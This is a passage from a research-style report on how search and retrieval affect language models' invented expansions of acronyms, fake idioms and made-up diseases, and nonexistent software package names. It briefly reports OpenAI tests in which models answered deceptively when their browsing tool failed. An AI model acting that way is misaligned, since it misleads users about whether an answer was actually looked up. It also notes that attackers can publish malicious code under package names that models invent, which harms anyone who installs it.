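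How much an empty search result proves depends on how complete the index is. Suppose people ask about 100 unfamiliar terms, ten made up and 90 real, and the index lacks 30 of the real ones. The search finds nothing for 40 terms, 30 of which are real. An assistant that answered "this term does not exist" in those cases would be wrong three times out of four, while "I found no page that uses this term" would always be accurate. An and colleagues' system, built for a company's internal documents, responds similarly. If its dictionary lacks a term, it replies that it cannot answer and advises the user to check the spelling or ask the dictionary's manager to add the term.

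### Better queries

The simplest remedy is to keep the acronym in the query exactly as the user wrote it. When Kotte told the rewriting model to expand and clarify freely, 42.4% of the finance queries gave worse results than the originals, compared with 23.6% when the instruction was to preserve all technical terms.

A system can also run keyword and embedding searches together. According to *RAGSmith* (2025), companies commonly do this because general embedding models cover internal acronyms and code names poorly. On Sciavolino and colleagues' questions, *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports a success rate of 73.3% for the combination, 70.8% for keyword search alone (BM25) and 56.6% for embedding search alone. The combination was therefore much better than embedding search but only slightly better than keyword search.

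Adding the field or a definition to the query should help when a term is ambiguous. Bornea and colleagues look up each abbreviation in the official vocabulary of mobile network standards and add the expansion to the query. On 500 multiple-choice questions about telecom terms, GPT-3.5 answered 80.2% correctly from memory, 84.8% with ordinary retrieval and 90.8% with their full system. An and colleagues have a model pick the question's field from a list and then look up the jargon in a company dictionary. On 58 questions from training material for new engineers, Llama 3 70B averaged 21.2 correct answers from memory, 27.0 with ordinary retrieval and 38.0 with their system.

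Neither result shows that the search itself improved by that much, because both systems also put the definitions into the model's input, and the model could have answered some questions from those alone. Both systems also need a glossary, and An and colleagues' system must first detect the acronym. In a separate test with random abbreviations, Llama 3 missed the acronym in three out of ten questions that contained only one.

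An assistant can also run several queries, such as one for "RAG" alone and one for each meaning the model generates. This is likely to find more of the relevant pages, but also more irrelevant ones, and the expanded queries don't cover meanings the model leaves out. For example, project managers use RAG for "red, amber, green", a way of marking how well a project is going, and neither query in the table above would find that. Bornea and colleagues instead search once, have a model draft possible answers from the results, and search again with those answers added. This raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points on a larger set of telecom questions. The drafts are still guesses, but they are based on retrieved text, whereas HyDE's drafts are based on what the model learned in training.

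### Asking the user

Sometimes no query can settle the meaning. *SciDr at SDU-2020* (2021) describes a passage in which LPP could stand for "locality preserving projections" or "load planning problem", and both seemed to fit.

The person asking may know which meaning is right. Suppose 70% of people who ask an assistant about RAG mean the computing term. An assistant that always assumes this meaning is wrong for the other 30%, and one question could prevent most of those errors. None of the studies above measured how well asking works, and asking about every acronym would be tiresome. A reasonable compromise is to search for the letters first and ask only if the results contain more than one expansion that fits. "Where did you see it?" is a better question than "Do you mean the AI method or the gene?" because it also works for a project manager, who may mean neither.

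## What the model does with the text it finds

Even when a search returns a page on the right subject, the model can still give a wrong answer. The page may not give the meaning of the acronym or term, it may contradict what the model learned in training, and sometimes it is false. The model may also write something that the page does not support.

### Related text that lacks the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked whether errors after retrieval come from the retrieved text or from how the model uses it. They call the text sufficient context if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text.

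*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. A page that explains how mistyped addresses cause 404 errors is relevant but insufficient. A page that places the room at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, is sufficient. The story about the room is a myth, but the definition of sufficiency doesn't require the answer to be true.

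Text that supports several answers is sufficient only if it also helps tell them apart. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. By the same rule, a page that lists ten meanings of BVI, including the right one, is insufficient if nothing in the question or the page indicates that the topic is helicopters.

Joren and colleagues had people judge whether the text in each of 115 question-and-text pairs was enough to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of their judgments. A simple check for whether the text contained the known right answer agreed with 81%. The researchers then used Gemini to label three larger sets of general questions. In one, MuSiQue, it labeled 55.4% of the texts insufficient.

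Documents made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o hardly changed (34.4% to 31.2%). These figures seem to come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. The documents contained enough information to answer 77.4% of those questions, so the models must have correctly answered many of the questions they had abstained on without documents.

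Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which retrieval failed, which are probably harder. The paper also compares one small model, Mistral 7B, on the same MuSiQue questions with and without documents. With documents, its abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8%, but its wrong answers also fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%, because it got many more questions right. This comparison doesn't isolate the harm done by insufficient documents, because it mixes them with sufficient ones.

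The results on the 115 questions that people labelled are small but easier to interpret (in per cent):

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstains | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstains | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
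| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

When the text was insufficient, every model abstained at least half the time but still answered 15% to 40% of the questions wrongly. These results are better than the paper's general conclusion that models in this situation hallucinate more often than they abstain.

#### Near misses are harder to notice than irrelevant pages

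Two studies from September 2026 seem to disagree about whether models can tell that a text lacks the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages and required it to answer only from them. It abstained in all 147 runs. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), Chen, Hua and Xiao told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions whose documents lacked it. These rates include any answer, right or wrong. The largest model tested had 32 billion weights, so the leading commercial models may do better.

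The kind of text probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues used texts that named the right people and events but lacked a fact needed to answer the question. In one example, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The passages name the director, Bong Joon-ho, and mention an award the film won in 2019, but they don't give his birth date.

They also showed that such cases are much harder for a simple program that counts how many of a question's words appear in the passage. The program ranked an answerable question above an unrelated one 99.3% of the time, but above an unanswerable question that people had written about the same passage only 57.3% of the time. Guessing would score 50%.

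A search for an acronym is likely to return pages that use it without defining it, because specialists often don't expand the acronyms they use. A paper on rotor noise, for example, may mention BVI forty times without spelling it out. The model can still infer the topic from the page, which makes an invented expansion more plausible.

Models can also treat missing information as a negative answer. In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a user asked how much a company raised through financing in December 2018. The documents covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised nothing.

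### Text that contradicts the model's memory

*ClashEval* (2024) measured what models did when their own answer and the supplied text disagreed. Its models are now old, but the results separate two opposite mistakes:

| Model | Follows the text when only memory is right | Keeps its own answer when only the text is right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
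| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All five models usually accepted a correction, but most of them also gave up many right answers when the text was wrong. A model can resist false text better without rejecting true text more often. Claude Opus followed wrong text about half as often as GPT-4o did, and it rejected right text no more often.

The developer's instructions can matter more than the model's own tendency. *In RAG We Trust?* tested a model on text that someone had tampered with after retrieval. The model was instructed to answer only from that text, and it did so even when it could have answered correctly from memory. When asked without any documents which team Kaepernick (the American football player) played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers". When the search missed the answer, it replied "Not enough information". The paper concludes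 that the instruction, rather than the false text, kept the model from using its memory.

That instruction made the model less accurate. It answered 83.7% of the questions correctly from memory, and about six percentage points fewer with untampered search results. However, the study used well-known names, and the model needed different instructions when it had no documents. Memory is of little use for an acronym the model never learned, so ignoring it should reduce accuracy less.

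An acronym can have different correct meanings in different settings. If a company manual uses RAG to mean "red, amber, green", the model's memory of "retrieval-augmented generation" is accurate but irrelevant to a question about the manual. The model should use the manual's meaning, but one trained to resist text that contradicts its memory could get the question wrong.

### A correct page and a wrong answer

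The NASA scientists' assistant got BVI wrong even with sentences from their papers in its input. In Joren and colleagues' test, models gave wrong answers to 3.2% to 25.4% of the questions for which people had judged the text sufficient. Some errors came from failing to combine facts or do arithmetic. Other answers may have been marked wrong only because the text, though sufficient, disagreed with the test's reference answer.

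Models can also add information that is not in the text they find. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* describes a model that included Parkinson's disease in a summary of a hospital patient's medical history, although the records did not mention it.

The model can make such additions because the supplied text and the weights both affect every token. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a page on rotor noise raises the probability of "blade" after "BVI stands for" from 0.02 to 0.60, but "boundary" still has a probability of 0.20. If the software samples from these probabilities, one answer in five still starts with "boundary". The next word is then "value" with a probability of about 0.9, with or without the page.

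This suggests a way to detect the problem. For a word w, a question x and a retrieved text d, one can calculate

influence = ln P(w | x, d) − ln P(w | x)

where each probability also depends on the words already written. For "blade" the result is ln(0.60 / 0.02), or about 3.4, so the page made a large difference. For "value" after "boundary" it is about zero, so that word came from the weights. A low result is not proof of an error, because a fact that the model already knew and the page confirms will also score low.

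*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) proposes a detector based on how sensitive each sentence is to the supplied text. *ReDeEP* (2025) is a detector that uses mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal components produce its output. The research that traced GPT-2's acronym heads belongs to the same field.

#### Citations that exist and citations that support

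An answer can link to a real page, or quote it accurately, even if the page doesn't support the claim. An assistant could write "BVI stands for boundary value problem" and link to a real paper on rotor noise. The link would work, and a reader who glanced at the paper would find the letters BVI, but the paper wouldn't support that expansion.

A citation supports a claim only if the claim follows from what the page says, a relation researchers call entailment. Entailment is stricter than sufficient context, which requires only that the text allow some plausible answer. The rotor-noise paper could provide sufficient context for the question and still contradict the answer that cites it. A reader can check support by searching the page for the full expansion instead of the acronym.

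Even a citation that passes this test may lead to a false page.

### Three terms with no real meaning

In April 2025, people noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, would explain sayings that nobody uses. A *WIRED* report by Brian Barrett, whose opening Zwicky (2025) reproduces in *Hallucinated proverbs*, told readers to search for any made-up phrase followed by the word "meaning". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the overview explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that you can't trick someone a second time after tricking them once.

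Willison (2025) searched Google for "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", a phrase he had just invented. Google's overview explained it as meaning that a well-meaning or harmless person can't stop a large, destructive event. Very probably no page had explained the phrase before that search, so the model must have built the meaning from the words. Google told Android Authority that its systems look for the most relevant results "based on the limited web content available", and that an overview will sometimes appear "in an effort to provide helpful context". For an invented saying, an overview would help most by stating that no page explains it.

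The disease "bixonimania" did have pages about it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented this eye and eyelid condition, supposedly caused by screens, to show her students where language models get their information. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers without peer review, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Chatbots then began to mention the disease, including ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*.

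In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described red eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested the invented disease, bixonimania, only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned blue light from screens. A peer-reviewed journal article later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She believes this made the chatbots treat it as more credible.

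She names both training data and live web search as ways that false information can reach a chatbot, but does not separate the two. The chatbots also did not simply repeat a bad source, because the preprints said that the entire paper was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship *Enterprise*. A model given the full text had enough information to answer that the disease was fictional. A retrieval system that supplied only a short passage about symptoms could have left the warnings out.

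The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" entered scientific papers by accident. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy, which forms an image by moving a beam of electrons across a sample. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the error to two papers from the 1950s that were printed in columns. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase also appeared in the English text of Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by one dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

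To test whether models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them pieces of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models most likely picked it up from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The test shows that the models learned the phrase from training text, but not that they caused it to spread, and the papers from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3.

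When Retraction Watch (2025) asked Elsevier about one of the papers, a spokesperson said that the journal's editor had accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Like Google's model with the swan, the editor had worked out a plausible meaning from the words alone. Elsevier later issued a correction, according to Snoswell and colleagues.

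The three cases need different remedies. A check for sufficient context should stop the model from explaining the swan saying, because no page explains it. The check would not stop an answer about bixonimania, because a passage describing the disease answers the question, and the definition of sufficient context allows false answers. "Vegetative electron microscopy" entered the models during training, so an assistant could repeat it without searching. A search today could find the papers that use the phrase or the articles that expose it, and the answer may depend on which rank higher.

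### Why obscure names are the most exposed

Four false pages can hardly affect an answer about conjunctivitis. If 10,000 pages discuss the disease and the search engine ranks them without regard to accuracy, the chance that any of the four appears in the first ten results is about 0.4%. At first, the team's two posts and two preprints were the only pages about bixonimania, so any search that found the name would find them.

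If a name is well known, the model can also compare the retrieved page with what it learned in training. This protection is weak, because GPT-4o followed false text over its own correct answer 60.8% of the time in *ClashEval*. With an unfamiliar name, the model has no answer of its own to compare with the page.

Agreement between pages is also weaker evidence when a term is rare. The four bixonimania texts came from one team, and the journal article relied on a preprint, so the five sources amounted to one. The same could happen with an acronym if someone published a model's invented expansion in an online glossary and other sites copied it. Later searches would then return several pages that agreed.

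### What the defences cost

The simplest defence at this stage is to tell the model to abstain when the text lacks the answer. Chen and colleagues also gave their twelve models 300 questions with sufficient text, to see how often the instruction made them refuse wrongly. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Answers despite insufficient text | Refuses despite sufficient text |
|---|---|---|
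| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

Of the four models in the table, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B answered the fewest unanswerable questions but refused the most answerable ones. The pattern is less consistent across all twelve models. Qwen3-0.6B, for instance, did badly on both kinds of question.

Training a model to abstain did not work well either. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples from MuSiQue, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 of the examples with insufficient text. The model's correct answers fell from 28.8% to 23%, and its abstentions from 11.8% to 2.2%. A version trained without the "I don't know" answers never abstained. This was one small model, and the training was unstable.

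Another approach is to judge the text separately and block the answer if the text is insufficient. Of the 115 labelled questions, 52 had insufficient text. A perfect judge would block the answers to all 52, which would prevent 21 wrong answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro and lose 5 correct ones. For GPT-4o, it would prevent 8 and lose 12, so blocking is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least one and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good. Blocking may be justified for an unfamiliar medical abbreviation, since the reader could not check even a correct answer against insufficient text.

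Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's own estimate of its confidence, so that the system would lose fewer correct answers. They fitted a formula to predict errors from the two, and the system abstained when the predicted risk exceeded a set limit. A developer can make this limit strict for medicine or loose for casual questions. On one set of questions, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of them, its answers were more than 5 percentage points more accurate with the combined method than with confidence alone. The sufficiency judgment gave no improvement for Gemma on MuSiQue.

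Joren and colleagues used a judge with 24 billion weights for this system, which takes a lot of computation to run on every question. Chen and colleagues built one that needs less, called RINSE, whose largest part has 1.5 billion weights. In 36.5 milliseconds per question, it checks whether the text covers every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages together as sufficient. Across six sets of questions, RINSE ranked a sufficient example above an insufficient one 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model. On its worst set it was right only 68.4% of the time, so a system that relied on it alone would block many good answers.

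When the retrieved text is insufficient, a system can also search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that repeats the search until it finds sufficient context. This could help when one document uses an acronym and another defines it, but it could do harm when the term is made up, because every further search is another chance to find a misleading page.

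None of these methods detects a false page. Comparing independent sources can, but many rare terms have only one. If, for example, 60 of 100 rare terms each had a single page defining them, and 57 of those pages were right, an assistant that required a second source would avoid 3 wrong answers and withhold 57 correct ones. It could instead give the definition and say that it found only one source. For bixonimania, that answer would have been accurate if the assistant had also recognised that the four texts came from the same team.

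## How much retrieval reduces these errors

No published study seems to have compared how often a model invents acronym expansions with and without a search tool, keeping everything else the same. The closest is the test of abbreviations in Java programs, where showing GPT-4o three lines of code on either side cut its errors from 781 to 231. That test gave the model more context but did not involve looking up definitions.

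On related tasks, retrieval usually removes between a sixth and three quarters of the errors, but sometimes it removes hardly any or adds more.

### Acronyms with a list of candidates

*DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* describes the system that won TextMine'26, a competition on documents from the French national railway, SNCF. Each of the 519 test items was a short passage with one acronym and a list of possible expansions. One list for EP had eleven expansions, including "embranchement particulier" (a private siding) and "enquête publique" (a public inquiry).

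The researchers compiled a glossary from public railway glossaries, SNCF documents and the competition's training examples. The system looked up each acronym in this glossary and added the entries to the prompt. If the acronym also occurred in the training examples, the system included as many as six similar passages with their answers. Several models, including Claude 4.1 Opus, then voted on the expansion.

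The system reached an F1 score of 0.9069, ahead of the runner-up's 0.8814. F1 combines precision P, the share of chosen expansions that are right, with recall R, the share of right expansions that the system chose:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score doesn't show how much the glossary helped, because all five versions the researchers compared include it. In their conclusion, they still credit retrieval with an improvement. The largest gain they measured, from 0.8571 to 0.8940 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from switching between two prompts depending on how hard the acronym looked.

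The glossary may have given the models little new information. In one prompt that the paper prints in full, the acronym MA has six candidate expansions, and the glossary repeats five of them and adds no others. The models also only had to mark each candidate true or false, so they could not invent an expansion. No candidate was correct in 68 of the 492 training examples. The models could still pick one in such cases, but the F1 score does not separate those cases from the rest.

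Two of the glossary systems described earlier were compared with a model without retrieval. On Bornea and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about telecom terms, ordinary document search removed 23% of GPT-3.5's errors. On An and colleagues' questions about company jargon, it removed 16% of Llama 3's. The full systems, which also looked terms up in a glossary, removed 54% and 46%, respectively. These are the best available estimates for technical terms, but they come from two small tests of old models, and the full systems did more than add a glossary.

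### Names of software packages that do not exist

A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry. When a model recommends packages, it sometimes makes up a plausible name, much as it makes up acronym expansions. These errors are easy to count because a program can check each name against the registry. They are also dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for people to install it.

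Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, studied more than 576,000 code samples. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, report that at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models in that study and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. Retrieval reduced these rates substantially, as did further training (fine-tuning) on examples with real package names.

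*PackMonitor* (2026) reports that fine-tuning has cut the rate of invented names to as low as 2.66% for some models, but attackers can exploit any that remain. Developers also have to repeat the fine-tuning for each new model or version.

Djire and colleagues tested retrieval on eight small open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They wrote 1,000 programming requests for each of four languages, based on the descriptions of popular packages, and asked the models to recommend packages for each request. With retrieval, the prompt also included information on five packages from the registry. The main measure is the share of recommended packages that do not exist:

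package hallucination rate = invented packages / all recommended packages

The average rate fell from 29.7% to 18.1%. It fell by 11 to 25 percentage points in Python, Ruby and Rust but rose by 13 points in JavaScript. The smallest Gemma model's rate fell from 53.9% to 3.5% in Ruby but rose from 33.7% to 60.9% in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the index or settings for the JavaScript registry. If so, a method that works well elsewhere can still raise the rate when the search behind it is poor.

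The paper is inconsistent about how often retrieval helped. The abstract reports an improvement in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language, but the rates in the results show an improvement in 24. The rates also show that Mistral 7B got slightly worse in Rust, although the paper states that no model got worse outside JavaScript.

The benefit is also hard to measure exactly. The three runs with retrieval gave almost identical results, so they may have used less random sampling than the baseline, which ran at a temperature of 1. Even without retrieval, always choosing the most probable token lowered the average rate to 25.6%.

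Earlier studies also counted some real modules as invented. Python comes with modules such as "math" that programmers never install from the registry, so a check against the registry alone marks them as nonexistent. Across all the models' pooled Python recommendations, this mistake would raise the share counted as invented from 24.7% to 32.3% without retrieval and from 11.5% to 14.3% with it. Retrieval would then appear to lower that share by 18 percentage points instead of 13.

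#### Real names that do not fit

A model can avoid inventing a package by copying one of the five names in its prompt, whether or not it suits the task. Djire and colleagues therefore also measured how many recommendations were both real and relevant. Retrieval prevented more inventions, but taking the most probable token gave, on average, the best balance between avoiding inventions and making useful recommendations. Retrieval carries the same risk for acronyms, since a glossary can supply a real expansion from the wrong field.

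The researchers also put made-up package names into the requests, which is similar to asking about a nonexistent term. This raised the hallucination rate by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby the rate reached between 80.9% and 95.2%. Retrieval and a method in which the model repeatedly reviews its own answer both did better here than methods that only change how the model picks tokens.

Package names can be checked against a registry, but acronyms have no equivalent list. The registry lists every package that programmers can install from it, so a name that appears neither there nor among the language's built-in modules is invented.

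### Made-up terms and a made-up world

Jung and Gonen tested models without a search tool on made-up terms such as "entermolecule chemistry". They also remark informally that search often helps the chat versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude abstain.

They also explain why search does not solve the problem. A search for a rare real term may return a few pages, but the model can still fabricate an answer because it learned so little about the term in training. Search may also work less well outside English, so a model may find nothing about a real term and abstain when it should answer. Some systems cannot search the web for reasons of privacy, safety or cost, and these are often used where errors matter most, such as in health care and national security.

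Retrieval can help a lot when the documents contain the answer. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used questions about a fictional world called Aventuria, with source texts in German. Without those texts, two models of different sizes received average ratings of 1.335 and 1.323 from an automated judge, close to the lowest possible. Every version with retrieval scored far higher.

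The larger model did no better from memory than the smaller one, but it wrongly answered with names from elsewhere in Aventuria, while the smaller model made names up. The few correct answers were about facts that are also true in the real world, for example that mangroves anchor themselves with stilt roots.

Models are unlikely to know a company's internal abbreviations, much as they did not know the facts of Aventuria. But the researchers chose Aventuria because models did not know it, so retrieval helps in their test about as much as it can.

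### A technical field that models partly know

Retrieval helps less when the model already knows the subject. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which researchers compress and heat a small capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. The same panel of judges scored the answers with and without retrieved literature. Gemma 4, a smaller model, improved from an average score of 34.7 to 48.5 with one retrieval system and 49.4 with another, mainly because it made fewer serious errors and fewer physics errors. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, did not improve significantly.

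Simple arithmetic can explain this difference. Let e be the share of questions a model gets wrong from memory, r the chance that retrieval corrects a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. Retrieval then reduces the error rate by

e × r − (1 − e) × h

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that retrieval corrects half of a model's wrong answers and makes 5% of its right answers wrong. If the model gets 60% of the questions wrong without retrieval, its error rate falls by 30 − 2 = 28 percentage points. If it gets only 10% wrong, its error rate falls by 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 percentage points.

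Strong models still need retrieval to expand a fusion laboratory's private abbreviations, because e is close to 1 for these even when the model is accurate on the physics.

The two retrieval systems differed in quality by only 0.94 points, less than the margin of error of several points. One answered about twice as fast as the other but used about 3.4 times as many tokens.

### One model with browsing on and off

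Developers of commercial models sometimes publish results for the same model with and without web browsing, but none of these self-reported results concerns acronyms.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety and accuracy, describes tests that use prompts from two public collections, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact prompts request detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places. FActScore prompts request biographies of notable people. OpenAI used an older model, o3, to list the factual claims in each answer and check them on the web. The error rate is the share of claims that are false.

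Browsing reduced the error rate of gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, from 1.1% to 0.7% on concepts, from 1.4% to 0.8% on objects, and from 3.7% to 1.0% on biographies, according to OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. For o3, the rate fell from 5.9% to 4.5% on concepts, from 7.9% to 5.1% on objects, and from 24.2% to 5.7% on biographies.

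Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies, but only a quarter to a third of the errors in explanations of concepts. For o4-mini, a smaller model, the error rate on concepts seems to have risen, from 2.3% to 3.1%. Biographies are full of dates, places and job titles, which are hard to guess but easy to copy from a page. Explaining a concept depends more on general knowledge, which the model already has.

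An acronym's expansion is an arbitrary fact, like a birthplace, while the explanation after it is about a concept. If this comparison holds, browsing should help most with the expansion, provided the search finds the right meaning. But a rare acronym may have only one page about it, or none, whereas notable people have many.

#### When the browser fails

OpenAI also tested models on tasks that required a tool, such as a browser, that was switched off or returned errors. Earlier models often invented an answer in this situation. OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking in training for admitting that it could not complete a task, and reported that it answered deceptively in 11% of these tests, compared with 61% for o3.

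When an assistant looks up an unfamiliar term, a failed search can look the same to the user as one that found nothing. An assistant that expands BVI after its browser has crashed is answering from memory, but the user may assume it looked the term up. Tests in which browsing always works miss these errors.

#### Everyday questions and newer models

Error rates are higher on the questions that people ask in practice. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts contained an error, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. OpenAI gives these rates only with browsing on, so they don't show how many errors browsing prevented.

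GPT-5 is now more than a year old. Newer models know more and probably gain less from browsing on general questions, but comparing figures across reports would not settle this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its safety test scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because the company keeps changing its graders and test questions. To measure what browsing adds to a newer model, someone has to run that model on the same test with and without browsing.

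### The results side by side

The table lists the tasks closest to this report's topic first. The rates for software packages are simple averages over the eight models. The row on unanswerable questions gives the share of those questions that models failed to decline. It comes from Xie and colleagues' test of nine models, described earlier. "GPT-5" means gpt-5-thinking.

| Task | Model and year of test | Error without retrieval | Error with retrieval | What stayed the same |
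|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway acronyms, chosen from a list | Claude and Gemini models, 2025 | Not measured | F1 score of 0.907 | No comparison |
| Telecom terms, multiple choice | GPT-3.5, 2025 | 19.8% | 15.2%, or 9.2% in the full glossary system | Model and questions |
| Company jargon | Llama 3 70B, 2024 | 63% | 53%, or 34% in the full glossary system | Model and questions |
| Python packages | Eight open models, 2026 | 22.2% | 11.5% | Models and requests |
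| Ruby packages | Eight open models, 2026 | 35.1% | 11.7% | Models and requests |
| Rust packages | Eight open models, 2026 | 38.2% | 13.3% | Models and requests |
| JavaScript packages | Eight open models, 2026 | 23.4% | 36.1% | Models and requests |
| Unanswerable general questions | Nine models, 2026 | 46% | 52% | Models and questions |
| Claims about broad concepts | GPT-5, 2025 | 1.1% | 0.7% | Model, prompts and grader |
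| Claims about broad concepts | o3, 2025 | 5.9% | 4.5% | Model, prompts and grader |
| Claims in biographies | GPT-5, 2025 | 3.7% | 1.0% | Model, prompts and grader |
| Claims in biographies | o3, 2025 | 24.2% | 5.7% | Model, prompts and grader |

Where retrieval helps, it often removes at least half of the errors. The tests were built differently, as the last column shows, so their results can't be meaningfully averaged. The unit is a name in the rows on packages, a claim in the rows on GPT-5 and o3, and a whole question in the others.

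### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The choice of questions can affect the error rate more than retrieval does. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 1.1% on LongFact's concept questions but answered 40% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen to be difficult for models, each asking for one short fact. In LongFact, the model can choose which facts to include and leave out those it is unsure of. Asking what an acronym stands for is like asking a SimpleQA question, because the question determines which fact the answer must contain.

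Counting claims also doesn't show how much damage one wrong claim can do. If an assistant expands BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" for someone reading about helicopters, then adds nine true statements about differential equations, only one claim in ten is false, but the whole answer is useless to that reader.

#### How abstentions change the result

The same results can look like an improvement or a decline, depending on how the test treats abstentions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model answers 100 questions about rare real acronyms:

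| | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| With search | 55 | 35 | 10 |

Accuracy nearly doubles and wrong answers fall from 50 to 35, so search seems to remove 30% of the errors. But the model gets worse by the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis uses, which leaves out the right answers. That rate rises from 50 out of 70 (71%) to 35 out of 45 (78%).

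A broken search tool that never returned anything could do very well in a test with only made-up terms, because empty results are a good reason to abstain, but it would be useless for real terms. So even if a larger test confirmed Jung and Gonen's remark about web search, the result would show only part of what a user needs. A fair test would mix made-up terms with rare real ones and report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each group.

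#### When a model is the judge

The package tests rely on a registry, but many of the other results depend on a language model's judgment. OpenAI compared the model that graded responses to its ChatGPT prompts with human graders, who agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people had. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model was grading OpenAI's own products.

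Small grading errors matter most when the measured rates are low. A grader that wrongly marks one true claim in 200 as false adds half a percentage point to every rate. That would hardly affect o3's 24.2% on biographies without browsing, but it would account for half of gpt-5-thinking's 1.0% with browsing.

A grader that searches the web may also favour answers based on a web search. If a model repeats a false claim from a page about a rare term, the grader may find the same page and mark the answer as correct. An answer from memory would benefit only if it happened to match the page. This should rarely matter for notable people, because many independent pages describe them. But the only pages about "bixonimania" at first came from the team that invented it, so the grader could have approved the kind of error the test was meant to catch.
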